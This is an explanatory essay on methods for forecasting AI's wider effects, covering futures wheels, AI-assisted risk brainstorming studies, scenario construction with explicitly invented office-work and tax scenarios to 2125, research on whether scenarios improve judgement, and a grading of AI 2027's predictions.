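Porter complained in 1995 that there was no research base on how best to carry out technology assessment or which methods worked. There is still little evidence. Two recent experiments tested ways of listing the effects of AI systems, but they share an author and some data, so they are not independent.

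*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) comes closest to comparing the futures wheel with unaided discussion. It reports on ten workshops with 54 people. To brainstorm the impacts of a chatbot companion, some teams used the wheel, some imagined what a particular user would see, think and feel, and others started from a blank page. The two structured methods did clearly better than the blank page. But teams tried each method with and without AI help, which left about one workshop for each combination, so a single lively team could account for much of the difference.

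Teams with AI help listed 48 percent more benefits, risks and remedies for the chatbot. Most of the increase came from benefits and remedies. The number of risks rose only from 80 to 96 for the chatbot, and from 42 to 46 for a medical system that helps to allocate kidneys. The risks people came up with themselves more often concerned society and the long term, while the AI's were mostly about mistakes a model could make. This suggests the AI was less useful for identifying higher-order effects, but the tool ran on GPT-4.1, and current models might do better.

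Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) tested a more elaborate use of AI in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*. Their program has a language model play people affected by a chatbot, such as a parent or a regulator, and asks each of them who else would be affected. These simulated people then pass ideas to each other. The researchers gave six teams a list of risks generated by the program and five teams a list from human AI practitioners, and all eleven then built futures wheels. The table shows the average number of risks per team.

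| Starting list | First ring | Second ring | Third ring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From practitioners | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 15.6 |
| From simulated people | 5.2 | 8.7 | 7.2 | 21.1 |

All of the gain was in the outer rings. Every team used the wheel, so the experiment does not show whether the wheel itself helps. Even the better teams added far fewer than four new effects per node. The other teams averaged only one, so their wheels may have been little more than sets of chains.

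The researchers also could not check whether any of the risks would occur. In a separate test, outside experts rated the novelty of the risks the program generated, but only those that matched something practitioners had already suggested. Earlier literature had described one of the risks they rated most novel, unhealthy reliance on a chatbot. The AI systems produced no match for 136 of the practitioners' 244 risks.

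People and language models therefore seem to miss different things, which is a reason to use both. People should probably fill in the wheel first. Participants told Govers and colleagues that they wanted to develop their own ideas before seeing the AI's, and one admitted that the team became "less critical of what the tool said" when time was short. Neither experiment covered causal loop diagrams or cross-impact analysis.

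### Common faults

The most common mistake is probably to draw a chain in which every effect has one cause and one consequence, as in Coates's path from television to divorce. The group can avoid this by asking what else could cause each effect and what else it could lead to. When two branches lead to the same effect, it should appear once, with two arrows pointing to it. Otherwise the group may count it twice.

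Many chains also leave out countermeasures. If the wheel shows courts falling behind, the next ring should include how judges and governments would respond, such as by raising fees or using AI to handle simple cases. For each harmful effect, the group can ask who it harms and what those people have the power to change.

Other entries have no mechanism. "AI makes people lonelier" does not explain who does what differently, so nobody can judge how likely it is or what would prevent it. A better entry would be "People who no longer go to an office see fewer colleagues, and some do not replace them with other friends." Glenn warns that a wheel can lead people to mistake a correlation for a cause. If office rents and employment fall together, for example, a recession could have caused both.

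A list of effects can also be skewed towards benefits or harms. Diefenbach and colleagues cite evidence that experts are too optimistic about technology in their own field, and they recommend concentrating on harms when the aim is prevention. A forecaster estimating the overall result has to look just as hard for benefits. In the office-work wheel, a group that listed only harms would include the former office workers competing for hands-on jobs but miss the new building projects that might employ them.

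## Writing a set of scenarios to 2125

A futures wheel or a cross-impact matrix gives a forecaster many possible effects, some of which could not happen together. Scenario analysis arranges them into a few consistent accounts. The forecaster picks a few open questions, assumes an answer to each, works out what people would do next, and repeats the process with different answers.

A set of scenarios suits higher-order effects because no single chain has to be right. In the office-work chain, the probability of all three steps (AI takes over the work, employees' share of income falls, and wage taxes shrink) was only 18 percent. One scenario can include all three, while another covers what happens if employees' share holds up. The analyst then compares the results. An effect that appears in every scenario probably doesn't depend much on the chosen questions. If an effect appears in only one,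 the analyst knows which answers it depends on.

### From nuclear war to oil prices

Herman Kahn began writing scenarios at RAND in the 1950s to think through how a nuclear war might start and how each side might respond. Companies later took up the method, most famously the oil company Shell. Its planners worked six years ahead and assumed "more of the same", until an internal study looking ahead to the year 2000 suggested that oil would become scarce and its price would jump. Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell's French company, knew Kahn's work and tried the method there, as he recounts in *Scenarios* (1985).

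Wack's team chose two uncertainties: how much natural gas would be available, and whether France would open up its oil market. Two possible outcomes for each gave four scenarios. The scenarios were little help because combining obvious uncertainties produced only obvious, conflicting strategies. Shell's top managers later received a more polished set of four and could not act on that either.

The planners made progress when they studied what each major player wanted. Iran, for example, was on course to pump oil faster than companies found it, so its reserves would begin to fall within about five years. Wack's team concluded that Iran would stop expanding production and try to raise prices. According to Salzburg Global, senior executives received the first oil-price scenarios by mid-1971, two years before the oil crisis.

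### The procedure

Analysts vary the details, but most follow roughly these steps:

1. Name the decision that the scenarios should inform.
2. List the driving forces that could affect it.
3. Set aside what is nearly certain, which will be the same in every scenario.
4. From the rest, choose the critical uncertainties, the open questions that matter most to the outcome.
5. Combine the possible answers into a frame, such as a grid.
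6. Write a narrative for each combination worth keeping.
7. Check each narrative for contradictions, and revise it.

In the office-work example, suppose a finance ministry wants to know how long it can rely on wage taxes and what could replace them. For that question, the ownership of AI is a more important driving force than, say, AI's effect on art.

McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios* lists four kinds of nearly certain outcome: population trends, economic action and reaction, the reversal of unsustainable trends, and scheduled events. Population trends and scheduled events are of little use in scenarios that run to 2125, because almost everyone who will be alive then has yet to be born and few events are scheduled so far ahead. One of the few is Austria's repayment of a hundred-year bond, due in 2117.

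The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has published an unusually full account of how it chose the critical uncertainties for the scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). The team began with 25 factors that could change important decisions, then cut them to nine that were as causally independent as possible. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. A finance ministry cares a great deal about job losses, but it should still treat them as outcomes in its narratives and build the scenario frame from their causes.

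Wack recommends including one "surprise-free" scenario that matches what most managers already expect. In his experience it rarely comes true, but people who recognise their own outlook in one scenario are less likely to reject the others.

A writer can find many contradictions in a scenario with simple arithmetic. Suppose employees receive 30 percent of national income and government spending equals 40 percent of national income. Even a tax that took all their pay would not cover the spending, so the writer has to explain where the rest of the money comes from. The writer should also check that each person or organisation has the motive and means to act as described.

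### Two axes or many factors

The simplest frame is a two-axis grid, like the one Wack used in France. Two questions with two answers each give four scenarios, which readers can remember and compare. But a grid varies only two things, and authors can easily make assumptions about everything else without noticing.

Morphological analysis handles more factors. The analyst lists several possible states for each factor, forms every combination, and discards those that contain an inconsistent pair. Here is an example with five factors and three states each:

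- AGI arrives by 2050, arrives between 2051 and 2125, or has not arrived by 2125.
- AGI spreads through the economy fast, spreads slowly, or does not exist.
- Control over AGI is concentrated, is dispersed, or does not exist because there is no AGI.
- The government's main source of revenue is wages, consumption or property (including AI companies).
- Households' main source of income is wages, property or government payments.

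Five factors with three states each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Contradictions usually show up between pairs of states, so scenario writers can check the pairs instead of reading every combination. The five factors form ten pairs, each with 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of states, so there are 90 pairs of states to check. Ruling out one of these removes 27 combinations, because the other three factors have 3³ = 27 possible sets of states.

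| Pairs ruled out | Reason | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 243 |
| 12 pairs that combine "no AGI" with a state that requires AGI, or the reverse | Contradictory | 81 |
| Revenue mainly from wages, household income mainly from government payments | Taxes would have to be extremely high | 72 |
| No AGI, household income mainly from property or from government payments (2 pairs) | Implausible, since people would still do much of the work | 67 |

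To check wage taxes against government payments, suppose "mainly" means more than half and the government does not borrow. Payments to households would then exceed wages, and wage taxes would have to cover more than half of the payments. The government would have to take more than 50 percent of all wages even if it spent nothing on anything else. If payments were only half of its spending, it would have to take more than 100 percent of wages.

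The fast spread of AGI doesn't rule out a scenario in which households live mainly on wages. If a few essential tasks still need people, those tasks could be very well paid, as in the growth models with weak links.

Ruling out 15 of the 90 pairs leaves 67 combinations, still far too many to write up. The analyst has to group similar ones and choose among the groups, so the final set depends on judgement no matter how systematic the first steps were. Checking pairs also misses contradictions that involve three factors at once.

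The Centre for Future Generations used this method. Its nine yes-or-no factors gave 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team checked pairs and triplets of factors to rule out some combinations, then grouped the rest into about ten storylines. For example, it ruled out an escalating AI rivalry between the United States and China in a world where AI cannot greatly speed up AI research. This exclusion removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. The exclusion is questionable because governments could start such a race in the hope of being first to automate research.

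The team also left out worlds in which powerful, freely downloadable models are not misused on a large scale. It thought misuse was more relevant to policy, though it did not consider these worlds unlikely. Readers therefore can't infer how likely an outcome is from how many scenarios include it, and the team assigned no probabilities.

The two methods work well together. The centre built its scenarios from nine factors, then placed them on two axes, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of development, to help readers compare them.

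### Choosing and testing two axes

The finance ministry could simplify the 81 combinations that pass the first check to five scenarios. AGI arrives in four of them, which differ in whether it spreads quickly or slowly and whether control over it is concentrated or dispersed. The fifth is a world without AGI.

The ministry needs measurable definitions. Spread is fast if AI does most remote office work within 20 years of AGI's arrival. Control is concentrated if five or fewer companies or governments run more than half of the computing power that AGI uses. Either condition could change over a century, so the axes describe only the first 20 years after AGI arrives, and the narratives cover what happens later.

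The axes also have to be reasonably independent. If fast spread almost always came with concentrated control, two of the four boxes would be nearly empty. The table shows two invented sets of probabilities, both assuming that AGI arrives and that fast and slow spread are equally likely.

| Spread and control | Loosely linked axes | Tightly linked axes |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, concentrated | 30% | 45% |
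| Fast, dispersed | 20% | 5% |
| Slow, concentrated | 20% | 5% |
| Slow, dispersed | 30% | 45% |

If concentrated control has a 60 percent chance when spread is fast and a 40 percent chance when it is slow, the axes are loosely linked and all four boxes deserve a narrative. If those chances are 90 and 10 percent, the axes are tightly linked and the analyst should replace one of them with a different question.

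Spread and control affect each other, but in opposing ways. A few rich companies might build data centres faster than many small ones could, and slow spread gives rivals time to catch up, so both effects would link fast spread to concentrated control. But companies with few competitors can charge high prices, which slows adoption, while freely available models spread quickly. We can describe a believable route to each box, so the axes are independent enough to use.

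### Five scenarios for office work and taxes

All the dates and figures in these scenarios are invented. In the first four, AGI arrives in 2030.

#### The Utility: fast spread, concentrated control

AGI is so expensive to build that four companies run nearly all of it. They charge much less than an office worker's wage, and by 2036 AI does most remote office work. With so few sellers, prices stay well above costs, and much of what employers used to pay in salaries becomes the four companies' profit.

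The government knows whom to tax, but the companies threaten to serve other countries first. After a budget crisis in 2044, the companies agree to give the government a third of their shares in return for a promise of low taxes. The dividends soon bring in more than wage taxes do, and from the 2060s they fund a payment to every citizen.

By 2100 the state depends on AI companies much as some states have depended on oil. Ministers who want to break up the companies would have to cut the citizens' payment, so none of them tries. The early concentration of control has lasted because voters now benefit from it.

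#### The Bazaar: fast spread, dispersed control

AGI turns out to run on cheap machines, and several developers publish their models. Thousands of firms offer the same service, so competition pushes its price down towards the cost of chips and electricity. By 2038 AI does most remote office work, and customers get most of the savings.

The government tries to tax computing, but people avoid the tax by running AGI at home or buying the service from abroad. Meanwhile, cheap design and legal work makes many more building projects possible, so good sites become scarce and landowners charge more for them. Land can't move abroad, so the government taxes it, and by 2060 the land tax raises more than taxes on wages.

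Families that owned land in 2030 have grown rich without doing anything. From the 2070s the main political argument is over who should own land, and some cities buy most of the land within their borders and rent it out. Few people in 2030 expected automated office work to lead to this.

#### The Toll Road: slow spread, concentrated control

Two companies control AGI. After an early accident, governments require a separate licence for each profession that wants to use it. Accountants get theirs in 2041 and lawyers in 2055. The companies also charge high prices, so many small firms keep their staff, and AI does not do most remote office work until 2062.

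Few people lose their jobs, because firms reduce staff by not replacing those who retire. Wage-tax revenue falls so gradually that no government feels forced to reform, and each raises the tax rate a little instead. To keep collecting 20 percent of national income from pay, the average rate has to rise from 36 percent when employees get 55 percent of national income to 50 percent in 2075, when they get 40 percent.

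Young workers bear most of this burden. In the 2080s they elect governments that tax the two companies' fees, and by 2095 wage taxes are a minor source of revenue. Change is slower than in The Utility, so governments have had more time to respond but less reason to do so.

#### The Long Refit: slow spread, dispersed control

Many firms sell AGI cheaply, but their customers have to reorganise around it, as factory owners did around electric motors. Courts and insurers take decades to settle who pays for its mistakes. AI does most remote office work by 2065.

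Office workers gradually move into care, repairs and the supervision of AI. Investment in machines keeps pace with automation, so wages continue to rise, as in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario. As more jobs disappear, professional bodies campaign for laws that reserve certain tasks for people. In 2125 wages are still the largest source of revenue, partly because these laws keep people in work. This is probably the closest of the five to a surprise-free scenario for people who expect AI to spread like earlier technologies.

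#### The Ban: no AGI by 2125

Sarma and colleagues mention several things that could stall AI, including a technical plateau, shortages of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation, but they don't develop the case. After the progress of 2026, a technical barrier that lasts a century is less plausible than a deliberate halt. But a halt would have to be unusually durable, since a ban with a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year would have only about a 14 percent chance of lasting from 2026 to 2125.

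In this scenario, a serious accident in 2028 leads the major powers to ban the development of more capable AI and inspect each other's data centres. Existing systems stay legal, and firms spend decades learning to use them. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* argues that wide use of current AI would be enough to change the nature of work. By 2055 AI does most remote office work, though it can't do most of the work in the economy.

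Employees' share of income falls only to 45 percent. But the population is ageing, so fewer workers support more pensioners, and by 2085 consumption taxes bring in more than wage taxes. Each budget crisis strengthens the politicians who want to lift the ban and use AGI to make up for the shortage of workers. The ban survives several close votes. If AGI were technically impossible, there would be no pressure to lift a ban, so an author should decide why AGI has not arrived before working out what follows.

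### Comparing the scenarios and setting waypoints

Waypoints are events in a scenario that let readers compare it with what actually happens. The table gives each one an illustrative date.

| Waypoint | The Utility | The Bazaar | The Toll Road | The Long Refit | The Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does most remote office work | 2036 | 2038 | 2062 | 2065 | 2055 |
| Employees' pay falls below 40% of national income | 2042 | 2048 | 2075 | Not by 2125 | Not by 2125 |
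| Wage taxes raise less than a fifth of revenue | 2050 | 2065 | 2095 | Not by 2125 | Not by 2125 |
| Largest source of revenue in 2125 | Shares in AI companies | Land | AI companies' fees | Wages | Consumption |

AI takes over remote office work in all five scenarios, even without AGI. In three of them, wage taxes become a minor source of revenue. How fast the technology spreads mostly determines when this happens, and who controls it determines what replaces those taxes. The ministry might therefore want to track the number of companies selling AGI as closely as AGI's abilities.

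These patterns are ideas to investigate, because they come from the author's assumptions as well as the frame. For example, if the government in The Bazaar had found a way to tax computing, land might never have become so important to its budget.

The order of the waypoints matters more than the dates. If AGI arrived in 2045, the dates in the first four scenarios would move about 15 years later, but the population would age on the same schedule. In The Toll Road, the cost of pensions would rise before the companies' fees had grown large enough to help pay for it. An author who changes the arrival date therefore has to rework the story as well as the dates.

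Early waypoints should be easy to observe. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans when AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or when it automates more than half of AI research. The ministry could tell The Utility from The Bazaar by checking whether the price of AI services stays far above the cost of providing them. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), each scenario is both a crisis for officials to handle and a signpost on the way to a larger transformation.

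### How published sets make these choices

Özcan and colleagues tell five stories: a plateau, dominance by a few companies, diplomacy, an arms race and a take-off driven by AI that improves itself. The stories run year by year and end between 2028 and 2032. Each has two endings that share the same early history, so readers can see where the paths separate. In the arms race, for example, China either invades Taiwan or blockades it, and the blockade leads to an uneasy truce. The team had expected the race to end in open conflict, but added the truce after outside experts suggested that rivals might act more cautiously.

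Detailed near-term stories are easy to check, but they become outdated quickly. In the plateau scenario, AI still struggles with basic reasoning in 2026, which no longer fits the evidence. In the take-off scenario, AI has made overall progress at leading companies 1.5 times as fast by mid-2026. Lifland and colleagues estimated 1.7 times for November.

RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of grid, with eight scenarios. It crosses two levels of centralisation with four outcomes: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because something halts its development. The paper defines AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task people can. Pavel, Ke and colleagues chose the scenarios for their potential impact instead of their likelihood.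 They reviewed the literature, then tested and revised the scenarios through 26 interviews.

Making the outcome an axis ensures that the set includes results officials would rather not think about, but the frame then does not explain how centralisation leads to one outcome instead of another. Pavel and colleagues concede that their axes are "not fully independent", so they list the assumptions behind each scenario. In the "Wild Frontier", for example, both powers grow weaker because AGI is cheap and easy to copy. If AGI stayed expensive, small groups could not challenge governments in the same way.

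The set has two scenarios in which development halts, one through a treaty and one through war. In the treaty scenario, "The Corked Bottle", the United States and China sign the treaty but secretly continue development. It shows that a scenario without AGI needs as much political detail as one with it.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a scenario that ends in disaster. The group's later *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, recommends a plan in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far better than people at everything) from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the plan plausible enough to aim for, but does not predict that it will happen.

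Even this slowdown would transform office work. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8 percent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. A "Citizen's Dividend" shares out the gains. A reader on the project's blog quotes a footnote in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. That is an average of one doubling every 16 months, somewhat slower than one a year. In The Utility, employment falls much more slowly.

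Recommended scenarios need convincing politics, because readers need to know how to bring them about. One commenter on the project's blog objected that Plan A assumes political leaders will adopt the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028, and that it ignores an obvious alternative, that the US government might take over the AI companies. Anyone who wants to use the plan would have to work out what would persuade each government to act, as Wack's team did with the oil producers.

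Another way to use desirable futures is backcasting, in which people imagine that they already live in one and explain how it came about. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop where 12 participants did this for two versions of 2045. In one, AI supports local production and direct democracy. In the other, people with and without AI enhancements live in harmony. The organisers supplied both futures and afterwards recommended letting participants write their own and adding more detail and data.

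These sets cover different periods as well as serving different purposes.

| Set | Frame | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Five stories with two endings each | About 2032 |
| Pavel and colleagues | Two levels of centralisation and four outcomes | No dates in the four decentralised scenarios |
| AI Futures Project | One recommended course | Superintelligence in 2040 |
| Lempert and colleagues | Two desirable futures | 2045 |

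Other exercises look less far ahead. For example, *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, considers the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years. None of the dates in these sets comes near 2100. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, a set of scenarios from climate research, do reach 2100, and the Centre for Future Generations studied them as a model. They combine broad stories about society with projections of population and economic growth. Someone writing AGI scenarios could borrow the population figures as a starting point, but not the growth figures, because the pathways do not assume that machines replace most human labour.

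The five office-work scenarios run 80 years past 2045, so they should become less detailed as they go on. An author can reasonably describe the first ten years after AGI's arrival year by year, and the next thirty by decade. After that, it makes more sense to describe whole generations and focus on conditions that could last, such as who owns the land in The Bazaar. Naming an election in 2093 would make the story more vivid but would not help the finance ministry.

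## Whether scenario analysis improves judgement

Writing and checking a set of scenarios can take a team months, so people should know what benefits to expect. Advocates claim that scenario analysis makes forecasts more accurate, reduces overconfidence and improves decisions. Each claim could be true without the others. People who become less sure of everything are less overconfident but may not forecast any better, and a firm can choose a plan that survives a surprise it didn't predict.

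There is little evidence on whether scenario analysis improves judgement, although 38 percent of Fortune 1000 companies reported using scenarios by 1981. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three experiments on whether scenarios change managers' judgement, all with students. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, complain that most authors explain how to do scenario planning and assert that it works, but rarely show how its recommended features produce results.

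### Forecast accuracy

The best test of whether scenario training improves accuracy comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2013. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned volunteers to no training or to 45 minutes of training in either scenarios or probability. The scenario course taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also taught them not to predict too much change or give competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1. The probability course taught people to start from base rates, average several estimates and extend trends.

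In the first year, about 1,600 people answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Some worked alone, some worked alone but saw how others had answered, and some worked in teams. The table gives the average Brier score for each arrangement, on questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so the figures here are half of theirs.

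| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.213 | 0.187 | 0.138 |
| Scenarios | 0.193 | 0.185 | 0.135 |
| Probability | 0.185 | 0.167 | 0.118 |

Scenario training reduced forecasting error by about 9 percent in the first week but by only 1 or 2 percent later. Probability training reduced it by 11 to 14 percent throughout. Over the whole year, people with scenario training did better than people with none, and people with probability training did better still. The researchers dropped the scenario course in the second year.

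The course also covered common errors in assigning probabilities, so the benefit may not have come from imagining futures. Nobody wrote a full set of scenarios, and the average question stayed open for about three months. The trial therefore supports a modest short-term benefit but provides no evidence about forecasts for 2050.

Scenarios can also make forecasts worse. *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental* reports an experiment in which people used a product's past demand to forecast sales and decide how much to produce. Those who also received optimistic and pessimistic scenarios made less accurate forecasts and worse production decisions. The scenarios may have distracted them from the data on past demand.

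Philip Tetlock found a different problem in the scenario exercises he describes in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The book is best known for finding that "foxes", who are open-minded and self-critical, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who stick to one doctrine, as LeCompte explains in a review also titled *Expert Political Judgment*. When events surprised them, foxes also came closer to revising their beliefs as much as probability theory required. They made 59 percent of the required change, compared with 19 percent for hedgehogs, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

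In the scenario exercises, however, the foxes' openness made their forecasts less accurate. Tetlock asked people to work through detailed accounts of how Canada and Japan might develop. As people elaborated each possibility, they gave it a higher probability, until the probabilities of competing outcomes added up to more than 1. The foxes inflated their estimates most.

Suppose a forecaster gives three competing outcomes probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. After writing a story about each, she gives them 60, 50 and 40 percent, which adds up to 150. Dividing each by 1.5 brings the total back to 100 but lowers the first outcome to 40 percent. If she had good reasons for the original 60 percent, the exercise has made her forecast worse. If she wrote down her probabilities before starting on the stories, she could see how far they had moved and ask whether she had learned anything that justified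 the change.

### Confidence

The classic evidence that scenarios reduce overconfidence is Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993). MBA students chose issues they cared about and forecast related quantities, such as a firm's market share or profit margin, with a range around each forecast. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges. Schoemaker attributes the benefit to using one bias to offset another. Detail makes a story seem more probable than it is, which can counteract people's excessive faith in their usual expectations.

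This study had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges just because they considered the question a second time. A wider range is an improvement only if the old one was too narrow. Someone whose 80 percent ranges contain the right answer half the time should widen them, but widening ranges that already contain it 80 percent of the time makes the forecaster underconfident.

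*Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996) did use a control group and found the opposite result. Kuhn and Sniezek gave 186 people one scenario, two scenarios or none, then asked them to forecast quantities such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made people more confident, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one. Kuhn and Sniezek separately measured how uncertain people were about the quantity itself, which did depend on the number and type of scenarios. A person can apparently feel surer of a forecast without giving a narrower range.

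Seeing a second scenario can even make people more confident in their forecasts for the first. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* describes an experiment in which people forecast what would happen in a given scenario. Those who had also seen an opposite scenario gave more extreme forecasts and were more confident in them. For example, someone estimating sales in a boom might give a higher figure after reading about a slump, even though the slump scenario is no reason to expect a bigger boom.

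The studies may conflict because some gave people finished scenarios, after which confidence tended to rise, while others had people write their own, after which it tended to fall. Writing scenarios may lower confidence because people find their own alternatives more plausible, or because they notice how many choices they have to make. This explanation is only a hypothesis, since it comes from comparing separate experiments. If it is right, a finance minister who reads finished scenarios may be more confident afterward than the officials who wrote them.

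Phadnis and colleagues tested experts instead of students, in one-day workshops for American transport agencies that were deciding which roads, railways and ports to invest in over the next thirty years. At a workshop for a seaport, the experts said whether the agency should make each of 15 investments and how sure they were. After they had used several scenarios, 70 percent of their judgements had changed, but their average confidence had barely changed, from 81.1 to 81.4 percent.

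Experts were least likely to change the judgements they had been surest of. At the port, after studying one scenario, they changed 37 percent of the judgements they had made with complete certainty, compared with 71 percent of all judgements. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because someone who is already certain can't become more confident. Still, the result suggests that a single workshop may leave most of an organisation's firmest beliefs unchanged.

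### Decisions

The evidence that scenarios improve decisions is somewhat better, though researchers have mostly used indirect measures of decision quality. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, ran an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced the framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented as gains instead of losses. It also had a more positive effect on decision quality than traditional planning tools did. But the students rated their own decisions, as Phadnis and colleagues note, and people may think better of a decision after a more elaborate exercise.

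In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) observed how people played a business game in which a successful strategy stopped working. Players who had imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore to switch to the one that won. The exercise helped less if a player had been very successful with the old strategy. However, the researchers had designed the game so that switching was correct. In a real firm, the same exercise might also persuade managers to abandon a strategy that still works.

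In their workshops, Phadnis and colleagues first gave each expert a single scenario. At the port, when experts changed their judgement of an investment that was useful in their scenario, 63 percent of the changes were towards a more favourable view, compared with 47 percent of changes across all investments. When the investment was wasteful in their scenario, 69 percent of the changes were towards a less favourable view, compared with 53 percent across all investments. The scenario people read can therefore influence what they choose, which is a good reason to show them several.

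Using several scenarios also made experts more willing to keep their options open. At another workshop, 27 experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The strategies ranged from building specific projects, the least flexible, to setting money aside, the most flexible. The share of answers favouring specific projects fell from 65 to 50 percent, while the share favouring the second most flexible option rose from 12 to 23 percent.

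Flexibility is valuable when the future is uncertain, but can be a mistake if a port urgently needs a new dock. The workshops had no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The statistical test also treated the 351 answers as independent, although each expert gave 13, so the result is less certain than it appears.

Evidence from real organisations is harder to interpret. One study found that firms using scenarios grew faster and made more profit, but successful firms may have more time and money for planning. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises two more recent studies. In one, leaders at NASA's Johnson Space Center rejected scenarios in 2006 that gave private companies a larger role, because many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight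 was unrealistic. The centre later formed partnerships with industry, and the researchers credit the scenarios with starting the change. The lead researcher had worked at NASA for over thirty years and knew the events well, but the partnerships might have formed anyway as private rockets improved.

The other study covered climate scenarios from 24 large Australian companies. Most gave little detail about how they built the scenarios or how the results affected their strategies. A published scenario is therefore poor evidence that anyone used it to make a decision.

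### Why detail is persuasive

Scenarios can mislead through the conjunction fallacy, because each added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the fallacy in 1983. In one experiment, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, many of whom used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland.

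The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and the suspension together. The two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, since relations are suspended in every future that includes both. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, and they seem to have judged how coherent the story was instead of how often such events happen.

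The error grows with the length of the story. If a scenario has ten steps and each has a 90 percent chance of following from the ones before it, the chance of the whole scenario is

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

A reader could find every step of a scenario convincing and still be wrong to expect the whole scenario to happen. If it has twenty steps, and each is 90 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all of them happen is about 12 percent.

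Critics who multiply the probabilities of a scenario's steps can underestimate its probability if they estimate each step separately. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, each of ten steps has a 99 percent chance regardless of the others, and if it is slow, each has an 81 percent chance. Each step then has a 90 percent chance overall, and multiplying these gives a 35 percent chance that all ten happen. The correct figure is 51 percent, because every step depends on the speed of progress. A forecaster should therefore estimate how likely each step is once the earlier ones have happened.

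Defenders of scenarios reply that a story can be useful even if many of its details are wrong, because other routes may lead to the same outcome. Suppose the ten-step story ends with governments taking control of AI companies. If they would still have a 50 percent chance of doing so when some step in the story fails to happen, the probability of that ending is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5, or about 67 percent. If the chance by other routes is only 5 percent, the probability is 38 percent and depends mostly on the story's details being right.

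Scenario writers can test whether an ending depends on particular details by removing them one at a time and asking whether the ending would still be likely. A reader who wants to reject the ending has to do the same, because an ending can be likely even when the exact story is improbable.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually good test case because it contains dated predictions that its authors have graded. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped that draft and started again. They later added a more hopeful ending. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 readers. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

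AI 2027 states that its goal is predictive accuracy, which sets it apart from most scenarios. Its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. They added a note in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings about this.

In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the first part of the scenario with what had happened. It estimated how fast each quantity was changing relative to the scenario, so that 100 percent meant on schedule and 50 percent meant half as fast. Overall, progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. AI Futures Project repeated the assessment in August and got 70 to 90 percent. The table gives the main results from both assessments.

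| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | Mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| AI agents are impressive but unreliable, and few people use them as personal assistants | Mid-2025 | Broadly correct |
| The leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October |
| The leading company's annual revenue reaches $18 billion | End of 2025 | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion |
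| The leading company is three to nine months ahead of its US rivals | Late 2025 | The lead was two months at most |
| China's best models are about six months behind | Mid-2026 | About four months behind, on one index |
| The leading company can protect itself against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees | Mid-2026 | Not achieved by August |
| China brings its AI companies into a national project | Mid-2026 | No sign of this by August |

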